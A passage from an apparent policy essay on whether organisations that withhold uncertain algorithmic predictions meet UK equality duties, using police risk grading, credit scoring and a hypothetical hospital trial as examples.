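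The duty applies when a public body buys a system and for as long as the body uses it. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a body is unlikely to meet the duty if it doesn't ask the supplier about calibration within groups. They give the example of West Yorkshire Police, whose software grades people's likelihood of reoffending as low, medium or high. A model trained mostly on men may misjudge women, some of whom offend because of violence or coercion by a partner. By the same logic, a force that withheld uncertain grades would need to know how often it did so for women, and how its officers decided those cases. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate, so a problem may stay hidden until a customer sues.

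Much of the unfairness described in this section falls outside equality law. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that these laws cover only differences connected with a protected characteristic. The UK has nine protected characteristics, and they don't include being poor or living in the countryside. The low-income borrowers whose credit scores are unreliable would therefore have a claim only if the threshold also disadvantaged a protected group they belonged to.

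### The best defence of abstention

An organisation could argue that an unaided decision does not disadvantage the person it affects. In criminal justice, Sargeant and colleagues treat unaided human decisions as the norm, and any use of an algorithm as a departure that needs justification. It would be odd to say that a judge harms an offender by sentencing him the way judges always have. The argument is weaker for a loan applicant who waits a week while others get an answer in minutes, but the bank could shorten the wait by hiring more staff.

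The organisation would also need evidence that withholding reduces errors. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that it does, but their evidence comes from the bail judges, who had all seen the algorithm's recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments may be more relevant, since radiologists in them became less accurate when they saw the AI's uncertain predictions.

A hospital could run a randomised trial to find out whether withholding predictions or showing them with a warning leads to fewer errors in each group of its patients. Suppose clinicians erred on 25% of group B's uncertain cases when they decided unaided and on 30% when they saw the prediction with a warning. Withholding would then prevent 15 errors per 1,000 group B patients. The hospital could argue that a warning is not a real alternative, because it would leave the protected group with more wrong diagnoses.

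The same trial could also refute the defence. If the unaided error rate for group B were 35%, the trial would show that the hospital's policy harms the people it was supposed to help, and the hospital would have to change it. A bank would find such a trial harder to run because defaults take years to appear. The defence is therefore strongest in medicine, where a later test can often show whether a decision was correct.
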